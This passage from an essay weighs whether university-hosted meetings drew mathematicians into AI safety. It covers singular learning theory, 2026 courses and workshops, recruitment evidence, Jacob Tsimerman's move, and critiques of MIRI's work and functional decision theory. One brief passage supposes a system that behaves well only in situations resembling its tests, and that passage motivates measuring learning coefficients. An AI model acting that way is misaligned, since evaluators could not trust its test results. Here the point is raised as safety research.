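In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much lower in a singular one. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, but its predictions depend only on their product, and the correct product is zero. If either one is zero, the other can take any value. Then λ is 1/2, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters would have a λ of 1.

The table compares two solutions, with numbers made up for illustration. One is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better.

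| Data points | Simpler: loss 0.10, λ 10 | More complex: loss 0.09, λ 20 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 69 = 169 | 90 + 138 = 228 | Simpler |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 92 = 1,092 | 900 + 184 = 1,084 | More complex |

The loss term grows in proportion to the data, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm, so the better-fitting solution eventually scores better. Here the change comes at about 9,100 data points, and it is abrupt. Because the scores are logarithms, a lead of only 8 at 10,000 data points means that the learner favours the complex solution by about 2,700 to 1, ignoring some smaller terms in the full formula.

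Researchers call a switch like this a phase transition, as when water freezes. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that, as expected, more data favoured solutions with lower loss and higher complexity in a small network. Chris Elliott spoke in Sydney about extending the theory to machines that learn from rewards. The resulting paper, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), found that sudden improvements in performance came with sudden rises in the estimated learning coefficient.

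This could matter for safety because two solutions may earn the same test scores by different internal methods. One system might behave well in every situation and another only in situations that resemble its tests. According to *Programs as Singularities* (2025), when two solutions fit equally well, the learner increasingly favours the one with the smaller coefficient. Measuring the coefficients could give a developer some idea of which method a network had learned, or at least reveal when the method changed.

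There is a large gap between the theory and this use of it. Watanabe's formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a lot of data, but developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. In a talk in Sydney, Ronan Hitchcock returned to the question "Is training Bayesian learning?", which is still open. Pepin Lehalleur added that the theory doesn't by itself explain how the structure of a computation appears in the geometry of the loss. Without such an explanation, a developer could know that a network had changed its method but not what the new method was.

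### One program that learns

Solomonoff's and Watanabe's theories both favour simplicity, but Solomonoff's measures it by the number of bits in a program and Watanabe's by how much change a solution tolerates. Troiani and Murfet proved a link between the two. For any Bayesian model that meets some technical conditions, they built a single program that imitates it.

In one example, the model has two parameters between 0 and 1, so its possible settings form a square. The program prints its first data point using the setting at the centre of the square. Then it picks one of the four quadrants at random, moves to the centre of that quadrant, and prints the second. It continues this way with smaller and smaller squares.

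If the squares stayed the same size, a small error would recur at every step and the total would grow without limit. Troiani and Murfet therefore shrink them so that the error in the logarithm of the probability at step t is at most 1/t². The total error is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, or about 1.64. The chance that the program prints any particular data is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 (e^1.64) of the probability the model assigns to those data.

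This program has a fixed length, so Solomonoff's forecaster already includes it and does no worse than the Bayesian model, apart from a fixed penalty for the program's length. By Watanabe's formula, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gives the data is then at most n × loss + λ log n, plus smaller terms. This is only an upper limit, since some other program may describe the data more briefly. It doesn't follow that a solution with a small λ corresponds to a short program.

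The paper combines an idea that the visitors taught in Sydney with the research of one of the organisers. Troiani had probably begun the work before he arrived, because when Wyeth gave his first lecture on 6 November, the schedule already listed Troiani's talk "Smooth Solomonoff induction" for two weeks later. Six weeks with Hutter and Wyeth nearby may well have helped, though.

### Courses and workshops in 2026

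The Fields Institute in Toronto is running a term-long graduate course, *Mathematics for AI Safety*, from 14 September to 9 December 2026. Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto lectures for three hours a week, in person and online. The course is limited to 60 students and has no formal prerequisites. It is free for students from affiliated universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars.

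The course has ten weeks of teaching and two of project presentations. One week covers agency and decision theory. Another covers game theory, including games between programs that can read each other's code, the setting in which FairBot cooperates. The other teaching weeks are mostly about how developers train, test, attack and interpret current systems. The grade depends on a final project, which should be a new contribution to the field, so the course does more than a lecture series to prepare interested students to become researchers.

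The reading list includes a curriculum by Iliad, which organised the second Pittsburgh conference, and lecture notes by Levine. On 13 September, the day before the course began, Levine finished a survey that seems designed for the mathematicians the Sydney organisers had in mind. It is arranged by branch of mathematics, and each section ends with a problem for someone with no experience of AI safety. The problem about FairBot starts with a small step, which is to write a program that searches for short proofs in a weak system of arithmetic, run it for two given players, and record how long the proofs must be before the players cooperate. A student could start on this without taking a view on the future of AI.

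Levine also gives such people a reason to take part. He distinguishes "artisanal" mathematicians, who work for beauty and understanding, from "industrial" ones, who use AI to prove more, and "civic" ones, who choose problems to benefit people outside mathematics, though one person can be all three. His appeal has a good chance of persuading mathematicians who see AI taking over some of their work and wonder which theorems are still worth their time.

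The American Institute of Mathematics in Pasadena held the workshop *Mathematical foundations for AI agents in complex environments* from 28 September to 2 October 2026. It started from the complaint that developers train models on isolated, fixed tests and then release them among people and other AIs. The organisers, Eric Mazumdar and Adam Wierman, built the programme around control theory, which studies how to keep a system such as an aircraft stable, and the analysis of equilibria in games. They asked participants to suggest open problems in advance and planned lectures only on the background to those problems. The US National Science Foundation was a sponsor, and the institute still had funding for a few more participants in early summer.

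Many of the workshop's subjects overlap with agent foundations, as both deal with several agents predicting and responding to one another. However, control theorists normally treat a controller as separate from the system it controls, while agent foundations researchers usually treat an agent as embedded in the system. The workshop announcement doesn't mention self-reference, Newcomb's problem or agents that reason about their own code.

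Two other American institutes chose topics on the internal workings of neural networks. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability*, a workshop from 31 August to 4 September 2026, included a warning that even an untrained network can yield explanations that look convincing. In Berkeley, the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute is due to host a winter school on predicting a network's behaviour from its parameters, without running it on samples. Its organisers include Andrew Critch, who proved that limited FairBots cooperate, and Jacob Tsimerman. According to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in 2026 and then founded a safety institute with Critch.

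Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in ten million uses, a million test runs have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. *Mechanistic Understanding of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Winer, 2026) describes a method that tracks the approximate distribution of signals through each layer of a network. For wide networks, it needed much less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, and it was particularly good at estimating the chance of rare events. The networks were untrained, and the harder task of extending the method to trained ones remains. The method is an attempt to address part of Soares and Fallenstein's worry about testing, without a theory of agents.

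### What institutes choose to host

Agent foundations made up about a third of the Sydney programme and one or two of the ten teaching weeks in Toronto. The Pasadena event covered a closely related subject, and there was no sign of agent foundations at the other events. The institutes mostly offered the mathematics of machine learning.

Mathematics institutes have taken a particular interest in singular learning theory. In 2023 its workshop with alignment researchers, announced in *Singularities against the singularity*, met at an inn in Berkeley. The theory was then a large part of the Sydney programme in 2025, and in October 2026 a Max Planck institute in Dresden held a two-day meeting on it. The page for that meeting, MPI CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days*, presents the theory as a meeting point for statistics and geometry and doesn't mention AI safety. But one of the invited speakers,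 Edmund Lau, works on AI safety for the British government and had also spoken in Sydney. Algebraic geometers who go to such a meeting for the geometry can hear about the safety research from people like Lau.

Agent foundations has fewer topics that an established field would recognise as its own, though it has some, such as Löb's theorem, which is part of mathematical logic and opens Levine's survey. Yet no Sydney session has provability in its title. Besides being respectable mathematics, a topic evidently needs people at universities who already work on it and can propose a meeting. Singular learning theory had Murfet, and control theory had Mazumdar and Wierman. Even Critch, with a mathematics institute available, is helping to run a school on neural networks.

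There is no public record of an institute turning down a proposal on agent foundations, so it would be wrong to conclude that institutes reject the subject. Mathematicians interested in AI are often interested in other parts of it. SLMath, the Berkeley institute hosting the winter school, also lists at least three events on using AI to do mathematics in its *Upcoming Scientific Events*. In Sydney, the organisers worked mainly on something else and invited three people to teach agent foundations. An agent foundations researcher who wants an institute's attention might do better to look for organisers like these than to propose a programme on agent foundations alone.

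## Did a university setting bring in mathematicians who would not have come otherwise?

The organisers of the Sydney programme believed that many mathematicians would work on AI safety if they had a clear route into the field. A university or mathematics institute might provide one in at least four ways, each of which should produce a different kind of evidence.

| How a host might help | What we would expect to see |
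|---|---|
| Academics find the trip easier to justify | Professors with no earlier tie to alignment, who come to a campus meeting but decline similar ones elsewhere |
| Doctoral students are already on campus | Recruits who are mostly young and mostly from the host university |
| Academic organisers state the problems in a form mathematicians know | Newcomers whose first project is in their own branch of mathematics |
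| The field looks less risky for a career | Recruits who keep their university posts or get new ones |

The location of a meeting matters most for getting permission to attend and for attracting students. A well-stated problem works just as well in a downloadable survey, such as the one Levine wrote for mathematicians. A week-long meeting also does little to reduce the career risk that young mathematicians face later, when they apply for jobs with publications that the hiring committee doesn't recognise.

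A university post deals with that risk more directly. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, jointly with Principles of Intelligence, Iliad's parent nonprofit. Principles of Intelligence also runs its own programmes under the name PIBBSS. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* announced a six-week stay at a London office to explore mathematical approaches to alignment. The organisers wanted residents to find philanthropic funding afterwards and continue their work. The Toronto fellowships last much longer and put a well-known institute on a mathematician's CV.

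### What do organisers know about the people who came?

The announcements, programmes and write-ups of the meetings in Cambridge, Prague, Pittsburgh and Sydney contain no follow-up survey of participants. The organisers may have run surveys without publishing the results. Without those results, it is impossible to say how many participants were new to the field or how many stayed.

PIBBSS published an assessment of its first summer fellowship, held in 2022. Over 12 weeks, 14 experienced alignment researchers mentored 20 fellows, who had backgrounds in subjects such as physics, neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. PIBBSS estimated that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20.

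PIBBSS's main reason was that many of these fellows had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Some changed their research direction or career, but PIBBSS didn't say how many and thought it was too early to tell who would stay. Something else might soon have drawn in even the fellows who first learned about alignment there. ChatGPT came out less than three months after the fellowship ended and got a great many people interested in AI.

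The estimate also concerns different people in a different setting. PIBBSS listed about five fellows from philosophy and about four from physics and related fields, but none from mathematics, and it didn't mention a university host. It noticed that fellows with academic careers sometimes aimed to write papers when a forum post would have been quicker, which delayed their results. It planned to be more careful in future about accepting people with such conflicting incentives. This is a problem for anyone who wants to recruit mathematicians, since most of them have academic careers to consider.

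MATS, a 12-week research programme with offices in Berkeley and London, reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. However, MATS advertises itself as a way to launch a career in AI safety, so most of its applicants presumably want one already. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have found work in the field without the programme.

Individual careers are more informative. Daniel Murfet, who co-organised the Sydney programme, is the sort of recruit the field wanted. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes him as a former professional mathematician at the University of Melbourne who worked on subjects including algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. In August 2024 he was due to speak at a conference in Berkeley that had no university host. In early 2025, many months before the Sydney programme began, he left academia to direct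 research at Timaeus.

Murfet was already working full-time on AI safety when he helped bring the subject to a mathematics institute. His university may have helped instead by employing him while he moved from geometry into statistical learning theory. That freedom to change subjects is an advantage of academic life, but it doesn't depend on a university hosting meetings.

Andrew Critch also joined the community before he ran the 2015 seminar in Berkeley. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme on rationality while a doctoral student in mathematics. He was later a research fellow at MIRI.

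Simon DeDeo, the Carnegie Mellon professor listed for Iliad's 2025 conference in Berkeley, also had earlier contact with the field. About three years before, PIBBSS had invited him to give a talk, as one of several speakers from outside alignment. PIBBSS did not need to hold an event in Pittsburgh to reach him.

### How much could a meeting of 35 people show?

Suppose someone followed up all 35 participants in one of the Pittsburgh conferences and found that 3 had since joined the field. Both figures are invented, but a real result from such a small meeting would also give little evidence of whether the university setting brought in mathematicians who would not have come otherwise.

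Three out of 35 is about 9%. If we treat the participants as a sample of the people such meetings attract, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 3% to 22%. At the low end, one person would join after a typical meeting of this size, and at the high end nearly eight would. An organiser deciding whether to hold another meeting would probably decide differently in those two cases.

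Even an exact rate wouldn't tell us how many of the three would have joined anyway. Suppose the organisers also followed 35 similar applicants they had turned away, and found that one had joined. That would be weak evidence that the meeting tripled the rate. If the meeting had made no difference and four of the 70 people had joined, at least three of those four would still have been participants about 31% of the time.

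The organisers would need about 260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level. With one meeting of 35 people a year, that would take more than seven years. Comparing a campus with a hotel would take longer, because the difference between two venues is probably smaller than that between going to a meeting and staying at home. Detecting a difference half as large would require roughly four times as many people.

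With only three recruits, interviews would be more useful than attendance figures. An interviewer could ask who first told them about the field, what they would have done that year otherwise, and whether they would have attended the same meeting if it had been held in a hotel. People's memories of their own motives are unreliable, but an answer like "my supervisor wouldn't have let me go to Berkeley" would suggest that the university setting mattered.

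Iliad is well placed to ask, since it has organised meetings both at Carnegie Mellon and away from universities. It could also keep in touch with applicants it rejects. If it ranks applicants by mathematical strength, those just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the programme. One cohort would be too small for this comparison, but Iliad could combine several.

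### Recruiting without a university

The first ILIAD conference took place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers planned for more than 100 people, with tracks on agent foundations, singular learning theory, causal models and computational mechanics, which studies how systems store and process information. Tickets were free, and participants could apply for help with travel and accommodation. The confirmed speakers included James Crutchfield, a pioneer of computational mechanics, so at least one eminent academic was evidently willing to come to an event without a university host.

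In the comments on the announcement, an organiser told a disappointed applicant that ILIAD received many more applications than it had places. A more respectable host can't increase attendance at a meeting that is already full, so it can bring in newcomers only if they apply and the organisers pick them over people they know.

The Iliad Intensive is a better test of recruitment because it is a course. Students meet in London for about six and a half hours of learning a day, five days a week, for four weeks, which is far more time than a five-day conference allows. Each student receives $5,000 for travel and housing. For the first cohort, in April 2026, Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants. It looked mainly for mathematical expertise, which it expected most people to have from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

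The Intensive required less mathematics than this suggests. One reader, who had taken university courses in calculus and probability and was teaching themselves linear algebra and real analysis, asked whether that was enough. Iliad replied that it probably would have been for the April cohort. The Intensive therefore recruited people who were good at mathematics, but some of them may have been far from doing research in it. A count of mathematicians recruited would depend heavily on whether it included them.

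Few of the course's 130 hours were on agent foundations in the narrow sense. One of the roughly 20 day-long modules was called "Agent Foundations", and it covered Löb's theorem, logical induction, functional decision theory and several other topics in a day. Other modules covered neighbouring subjects such as AIXI and natural latents. Iliad says in the published materials that the course is for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

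Before the first cohort finished, Iliad promised to publish the curriculum and a reflection on how the programme had gone. It published the curriculum but apparently not the reflection, and there is no public figure for how many of the 16 participants went on to work in alignment.

The number of programmes grew quickly, though. A June cohort followed the April one, and Iliad then announced four more between August and November, along with a three-month mentored research fellowship. It later added three more fellowship cohorts because very capable AI might arrive soon and because of the number and quality of the applicants it already had (Iliad, 2026). This suggests that Iliad could find suitable people without a university host, but it isn't evidence that the students would otherwise have done something else.

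Governments can also recruit mathematicians. In August 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) on a forum where users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, discuss their work. He announced an invitation-only conference in central London from 29 to 31 October and a fund of 15 million pounds for alignment research. He particularly wanted more theorists, including experts in computational complexity, and said that they need not have worked on safety before.

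One reader, who may never have read an alignment forum, replied, "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving sent a link to the institute's explanation. The invitation also offered some help with travel, which the Pittsburgh organisers couldn't afford. An academic could justify this trip to a head of department at least as easily as one to a university, so part of what a university offers is respectability, which a government can also provide. We can't tell from the invitation who came or whether any newcomers later changed fields.

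### Do good problems attract mathematicians?

MIRI tried to interest mathematicians in the early 2010s by turning parts of alignment into mathematical problems. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, wondered whether anyone had ever come for a nice problem and stayed because the argument behind it convinced them.

Another reader thought many of the problems were either too hard or too vague. Problems about what programs can prove are often intractable because programs are so varied. Problems in decision theory often ask for something that may not exist, such as a sensible account of what would be true if a false arithmetic statement were true. Someone has to decide what such an account should look like before a mathematician can begin. A working mathematician who occasionally thought about these problems agreed.

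A commenter who appears to be Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, co-organiser of the 2015 Berkeley seminar, was more pessimistic. He didn't think it was feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter, because few are willing to work on a large, unclear question for years. If he is right, a mathematician attracted by a familiar problem may end up doing the wrong work.

Other mathematicians like the subject for its own sake. In an essay for colleagues, alkjash calls parts of alignment research as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics, and gives the cooperation of programs through Löb's theorem as an example. While Levine was writing his survey, AI models generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas, and he has put these online for mathematicians to work on together. If a number theorist solves one and then takes up a second, that will be some evidence that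 good problems can attract mathematicians. It won't be evidence that a university setting does, because any mathematician can use Levine's website from home.

### Did AI do the recruiting?

AI's progress in mathematics may explain mathematicians' recent interest better than any meeting. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in a plane, and more results followed over the summer. These results gave mathematicians who had never thought about AI safety a reason to think about AI.

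*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes a change in mood among the author's colleagues. In 2025, they met the argument that AI might kill everyone with incredulous stares. In 2026, they still stared, but then asked what they should do, and the author had no good answer. Private conversations had persuaded about 20 people to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, but the author thought the conversations worked only because these people were colleagues or students who already trusted the author.

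But fear for one's job doesn't necessarily lead to safety research. The same author reported that senior mathematicians were joining the leading AI companies without having spent five minutes considering the risk of extinction. AI's progress can make a mathematician want to change careers, but which new career they choose may depend on whom they talk to first. In that case, AI's progress and a university setting could both have helped bring in the same recruit.

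Many mathematicians didn't want to change careers. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. To the reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. They used it to search the literature or fill in details, and expected to keep coming up with the ideas themselves. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, thought AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them.

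Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told the reporter that younger mathematicians were generally more anxious because they were less established. Alkjash makes a similar point, and thinks it would be easy to get worried doctoral students and postdocs to start reading groups on alignment, if only as a backup plan. Many universities already have AI safety groups, but alkjash says they are much less active in mathematics departments. If so, contact with students is probably the most promising of the four ways a host might help, though the essay reports no results from trying it.

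By the autumn, senior mathematicians were also discussing safety. In October 2026 Harvard's CMSA brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry to discuss how AI was changing their research. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between academia, companies and governments to advance AI safety, among other aims. The summit was an academic event, but it was held because of AI's progress.

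If AI was the main reason mathematicians came, interest should have risen in 2026 both on and off campus, including among mathematicians who had never been to a meeting on alignment. If university meetings were the main reason, interest should have risen earlier and mainly around the hosts. The little evidence available fits the first pattern better. Iliad expanded rapidly outside universities, and the mood among mathematicians changed in 2026, eleven years after the Cambridge conference. But nobody seems to have compared departments that hosted a meeting with departments that didn't.

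### How Jacob Tsimerman came to AI safety

Jacob Tsimerman is the most prominent mathematician to have moved into AI safety. He won a Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 for work on number theory and geometry, and announced at a press conference that day that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he believed that no issue today matters more than AI safety, and that he could work on it best at an AI laboratory.

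His interest had grown over several years. According to the Vietnamese report *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (Znews), he was sceptical of AI until he tried ChatGPT in 2022. He thought that if it could talk about chocolate and write poems, it should be able to talk about mathematics too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, July 2025) described ways in which AI might kill all or almost all humans. So he was worried about extinction at least ten months before the unit distance result.

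AI's mathematical progress seems to have affected the timing of his move more than his reasons for it. In an interview summarised in Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he said he had waited for years to see whether the technology would become as serious as some researchers claimed. Then he watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know whether the career he would be training them for would exist.

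None of these accounts mentions a workshop, course or conference that led Tsimerman to AI safety, though journalists were more interested in the medal and in OpenAI and may have left one out. The one link to agent foundations that stands out is his friendship with Critch, whom he met at a mathematics camp long before any of the meetings in Cambridge, Pittsburgh or Sydney.

Academic institutions gave Tsimerman an audience. The day after the press conference, he told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to steer as many people as he could into AI safety. Quanta Magazine had already reported that he was organising events to prepare mathematicians for AI, instead of the mathematics conferences he would once have organised. If other mathematicians follow him, the Fields Medal will probably have brought more people into AI safety than any workshop.

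In September he and Critch launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is unclear whether he ever started at OpenAI. Jackson writes that he founded the institute instead of taking the job, but Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave from the University of Toronto to work at the company. The institute plans to work with OpenAI and other laboratories.

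MAISI is unusual because it will use many of a university's methods without being part of one. It plans to bring together up to 30 mathematics professors for a semester, starting in January 2027, to learn from people who build the most advanced models. It will hold seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as a mathematics department does, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, provided the first $10 million.

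MAISI's design makes it easier for professors to come. They are used to spending a semester away, many can return to their jobs afterwards, and they can tell their departments that a Fields medallist invited them. Very few organisers could offer such an invitation, so MAISI's success wouldn't show that an ordinary nonprofit can attract mathematicians without a university.

It may suit younger people less well. The institute is willing to skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts when speed matters. Spending six months that way would be a bigger risk for a postdoc who needs refereed papers for the next job application than for a tenured professor. The postdoc might do better with one of the two-year fellowships in Toronto.

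### The best cases for and against hosting

One argument for university hosting is that it did bring in outsiders. About three quarters of the speakers at the decision theory meetings in Cambridge, Munich and Canberra had no clear tie to the alignment community. Most of these outsiders were philosophers because philosophers organised the meetings, and a mathematics department might have attracted mathematicians in the same way.

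They can also argue that the record before 2026 is a poor guide to what comes next. Few mathematicians were looking for a new subject in 2015, or even in early 2025, so even a good meeting would have recruited few of them. Now many are looking, and some will join AI companies because nobody has offered them anything else. Mathematicians work in departments with colleagues they trust, so a weekly seminar there would reach people who would never fill in a form on LessWrong, and it would cost very little to run.

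The known recruits offer some evidence that a university setting was not needed. Murfet and Critch were already in the field when they helped to run academic events, and Tsimerman seems to have come through his own use of AI and an old friendship. Iliad also filled its places in Berkeley and London without a university's help. If organisers spend a month finding a sympathetic professor and booking rooms, they lose time they could have used to teach another cohort.

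A sceptic could add that the meetings at Carnegie Mellon had the drawbacks of a campus without its main benefit. Organisers who advertise on the alignment forums and plan nothing for local students are unlikely to attract many new mathematicians, however prestigious the university is.

For the years up to 2025, the case that a university setting brought in mathematicians who would not have come otherwise is weaker than the case against, because no such recruits are known. It is more convincing for courses and jobs that start now, as long as the host does more than provide a room. A short questionnaire in the last class of the Fields Institute's course would provide better evidence than eleven years of meetings have. It would ask students what they would have studied this term instead and what they plan to do next.

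## Did university hosting make the work more credible to outsiders?

A good meeting can win over a mathematician in a week, but the rest of the department will take longer because most of them will only see the published work.

Researchers outside the alignment community can show they take agent foundations seriously by attending its meetings, reviewing and publishing its papers, citing or building on its results, or hiring and funding its researchers. A venue by itself can produce only attendance, because organisers can attract outsiders with rooms, travel money and a respected colleague's name on the invitation but can't make them cite the work.

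| Sign of credibility | Can a host produce it alone? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders attend | Yes, with invitations and money | About three quarters of the speakers at the decision theory meetings had no clear tie to alignment |
| They review and publish the work | Only with a journal's help | The 2021 special issue of *Synthese* |
| They cite or build on it | No | Hájek's paper, which thanks the 2015 audience but cites none of the speakers with ties to MIRI |
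| They hire or fund its authors | A university can, but a meeting can't | The Fields Institute's fellowships |

### What outside reviewers thought of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, so it asked for five of MIRI's best recent results and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four technical advisers also divided the papers among themselves, and Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

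Four of the five results dealt with the problem behind logical induction, which is how confident to be in a mathematical claim that would take too long to check. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, the funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

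The advisers also doubted that the work would make AI much safer. They agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, developers build the most capable systems with deep learning, so this objection has become stronger.

One paper did impress its outside reviewer, who thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. In it, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar studied how a proof-checking system can reason reliably about computations like its own. It was also the only one of the five papers that had already appeared in the proceedings of an established academic conference, a 2015 meeting in Nanjing on interactive theorem proving. A single review is weak evidence, but it suggests that academics were readier to admire work in a field they already knew.

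MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research was good, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence about the research's quality. Suppose you start with a 50% credence that the work is good, and that reviewers would be unimpressed by good work of this kind 80% of the time and by poor work 90% of the time. An unimpressed review should then lower your credence only to 47%.

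Researchers in that position will struggle to win over outsiders through papers alone, so they have good reason to hold meetings. The long talks at the 2015 conference in Cambridge allowed the kind of extended discussion MIRI thought its work needed. A short survey of the philosophers before and after that week would have tested whether the discussion changed their view of MIRI's research.

The reviewers also never saw logical induction, the result MIRI considered its most impressive. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed it.

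Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant it had received so far. A year later, after MIRI had published its work on logical induction, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years.

These sums are weaker evidence of credibility than they look. The funder justified the first grant largely on other grounds, including MIRI's early efforts to publicise the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review. It also considered MIRI's values close to its own.

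Being based at a university may have helped more than holding events at one. In the same period, Open Philanthropy recommended $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, about 11 times MIRI's grant. One aim of Open Philanthropy's grants was to create more places for safety research in academia. The two organisations did different research, so the difference in funding doesn't measure the value of a university base. But more than a year after the Cambridge conference, Open Philanthropy still listed MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia among its reservations.

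### A referee's view of functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, and later published his comments in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wanted to explain why philosophers had been slow to take up the theory and, separately, why he thought it was wrong.

A functional decision theorist asks, for each option, what would happen if the theory recommended it. Suppose someone threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you pay a dollar. Under the theory, the right choice can be to refuse, as it would be for the stock-trading AI, because a good predictor rarely blackmails people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and refusing won't change that. One defender on LessWrong replies that you might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction.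 Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that how he came to be blackmailed is irrelevant to what he should do now.

The theory's advice depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. Suppose the blackmailer threatens exactly the people they expect to pay, and misjudges people with probability e. Exposure would cost you R dollars, and buying the blackmailer's silence would cost p dollars.

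- If you are someone who refuses, you face the threat with probability e, so you expect to lose e × R.
- If you are someone who pays, you face it with probability 1 − e, so you expect to lose (1 − e) × p.

Refusing is better when e is less than p / (R + p). For the stock-trading AI that must pay 100 million dollars or lose 150 million to a virus, the limit is 40%, so it should refuse even if the blackmailer is only moderately good at predicting it. If the price is one dollar and ruin would cost a million, the limit is about one in a million, so on this reasoning you should pay unless the blackmailer is almost infallible. Schwarz specifies an extremely reliable blackmailer, so his example stands, but it is stranger than it first appears.

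Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory, but he would rather keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two clones, a selfish causal reasoner defects. One that values the clone's points as much as its own cooperates, because with the payoffs from the FairBot example it counts 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Likewise, an agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer.

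This is a good answer for humans, who seem to have evolved both sympathy and pride. It doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes. Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours, but they could be more common for software that others can read and copy.

His most technical complaint is that the agent must suppose a false mathematical statement is true in order to consider the other option, because what a decision theory recommends in a given problem is a mathematical fact. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but there anything follows from the false statement. Suppose the theory recommends one box. Then "if it recommended both, the opaque box would be empty" and "if it recommended both, the opaque box would hold a million" are both true, so the agent can't use such statements to compare its options. Yudkowsky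 and Soares acknowledged this as the main open question for their theory. The agent choosing between two banknotes has the same problem.

Schwarz disagreed with the paper but didn't count that against it, since published arguments rarely convince him. He thought it made a significant point but failed his other three criteria, which were clear writing, correct placement in the literature, and coherent arguments for its claims. For example, it didn't mention two similar proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He recommended a second round of major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one. Schwarz denied that they rejected it because the authors were outsiders. Leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so they reject most papers by academics too.

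One of Schwarz's criticisms suggests that the Cambridge conference may not have brought the two groups together. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued against evidential decision theory using simple medical cases, like the one about smoking. Schwarz thought that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had already shown that such cases would have to be highly unusual. Ahmed and Price had organised the 2015 conference, where Soares spoke. Soares may have learned a good deal from a week with them, but nobody there could require him to answer their arguments before he published, as a referee can.

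Soares later had more success with a philosopher as co-author. Their paper "Cheating Death in Damascus", which argues for functional decision theory, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Schwarz was still citing the longer paper, which he had reviewed, as a preprint in 2022.

But philosophers did read it. William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to try to understand why academic decision theorists disagreed with the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He was negative about the theory but wanted readers to take the critique as a sign of respect for its developers. Schwarz said he had read the paper because a journal asked him to, and MacAskill said he wrote at Carl Shulman's suggestion; neither credited a conference.

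### Complaints in both directions

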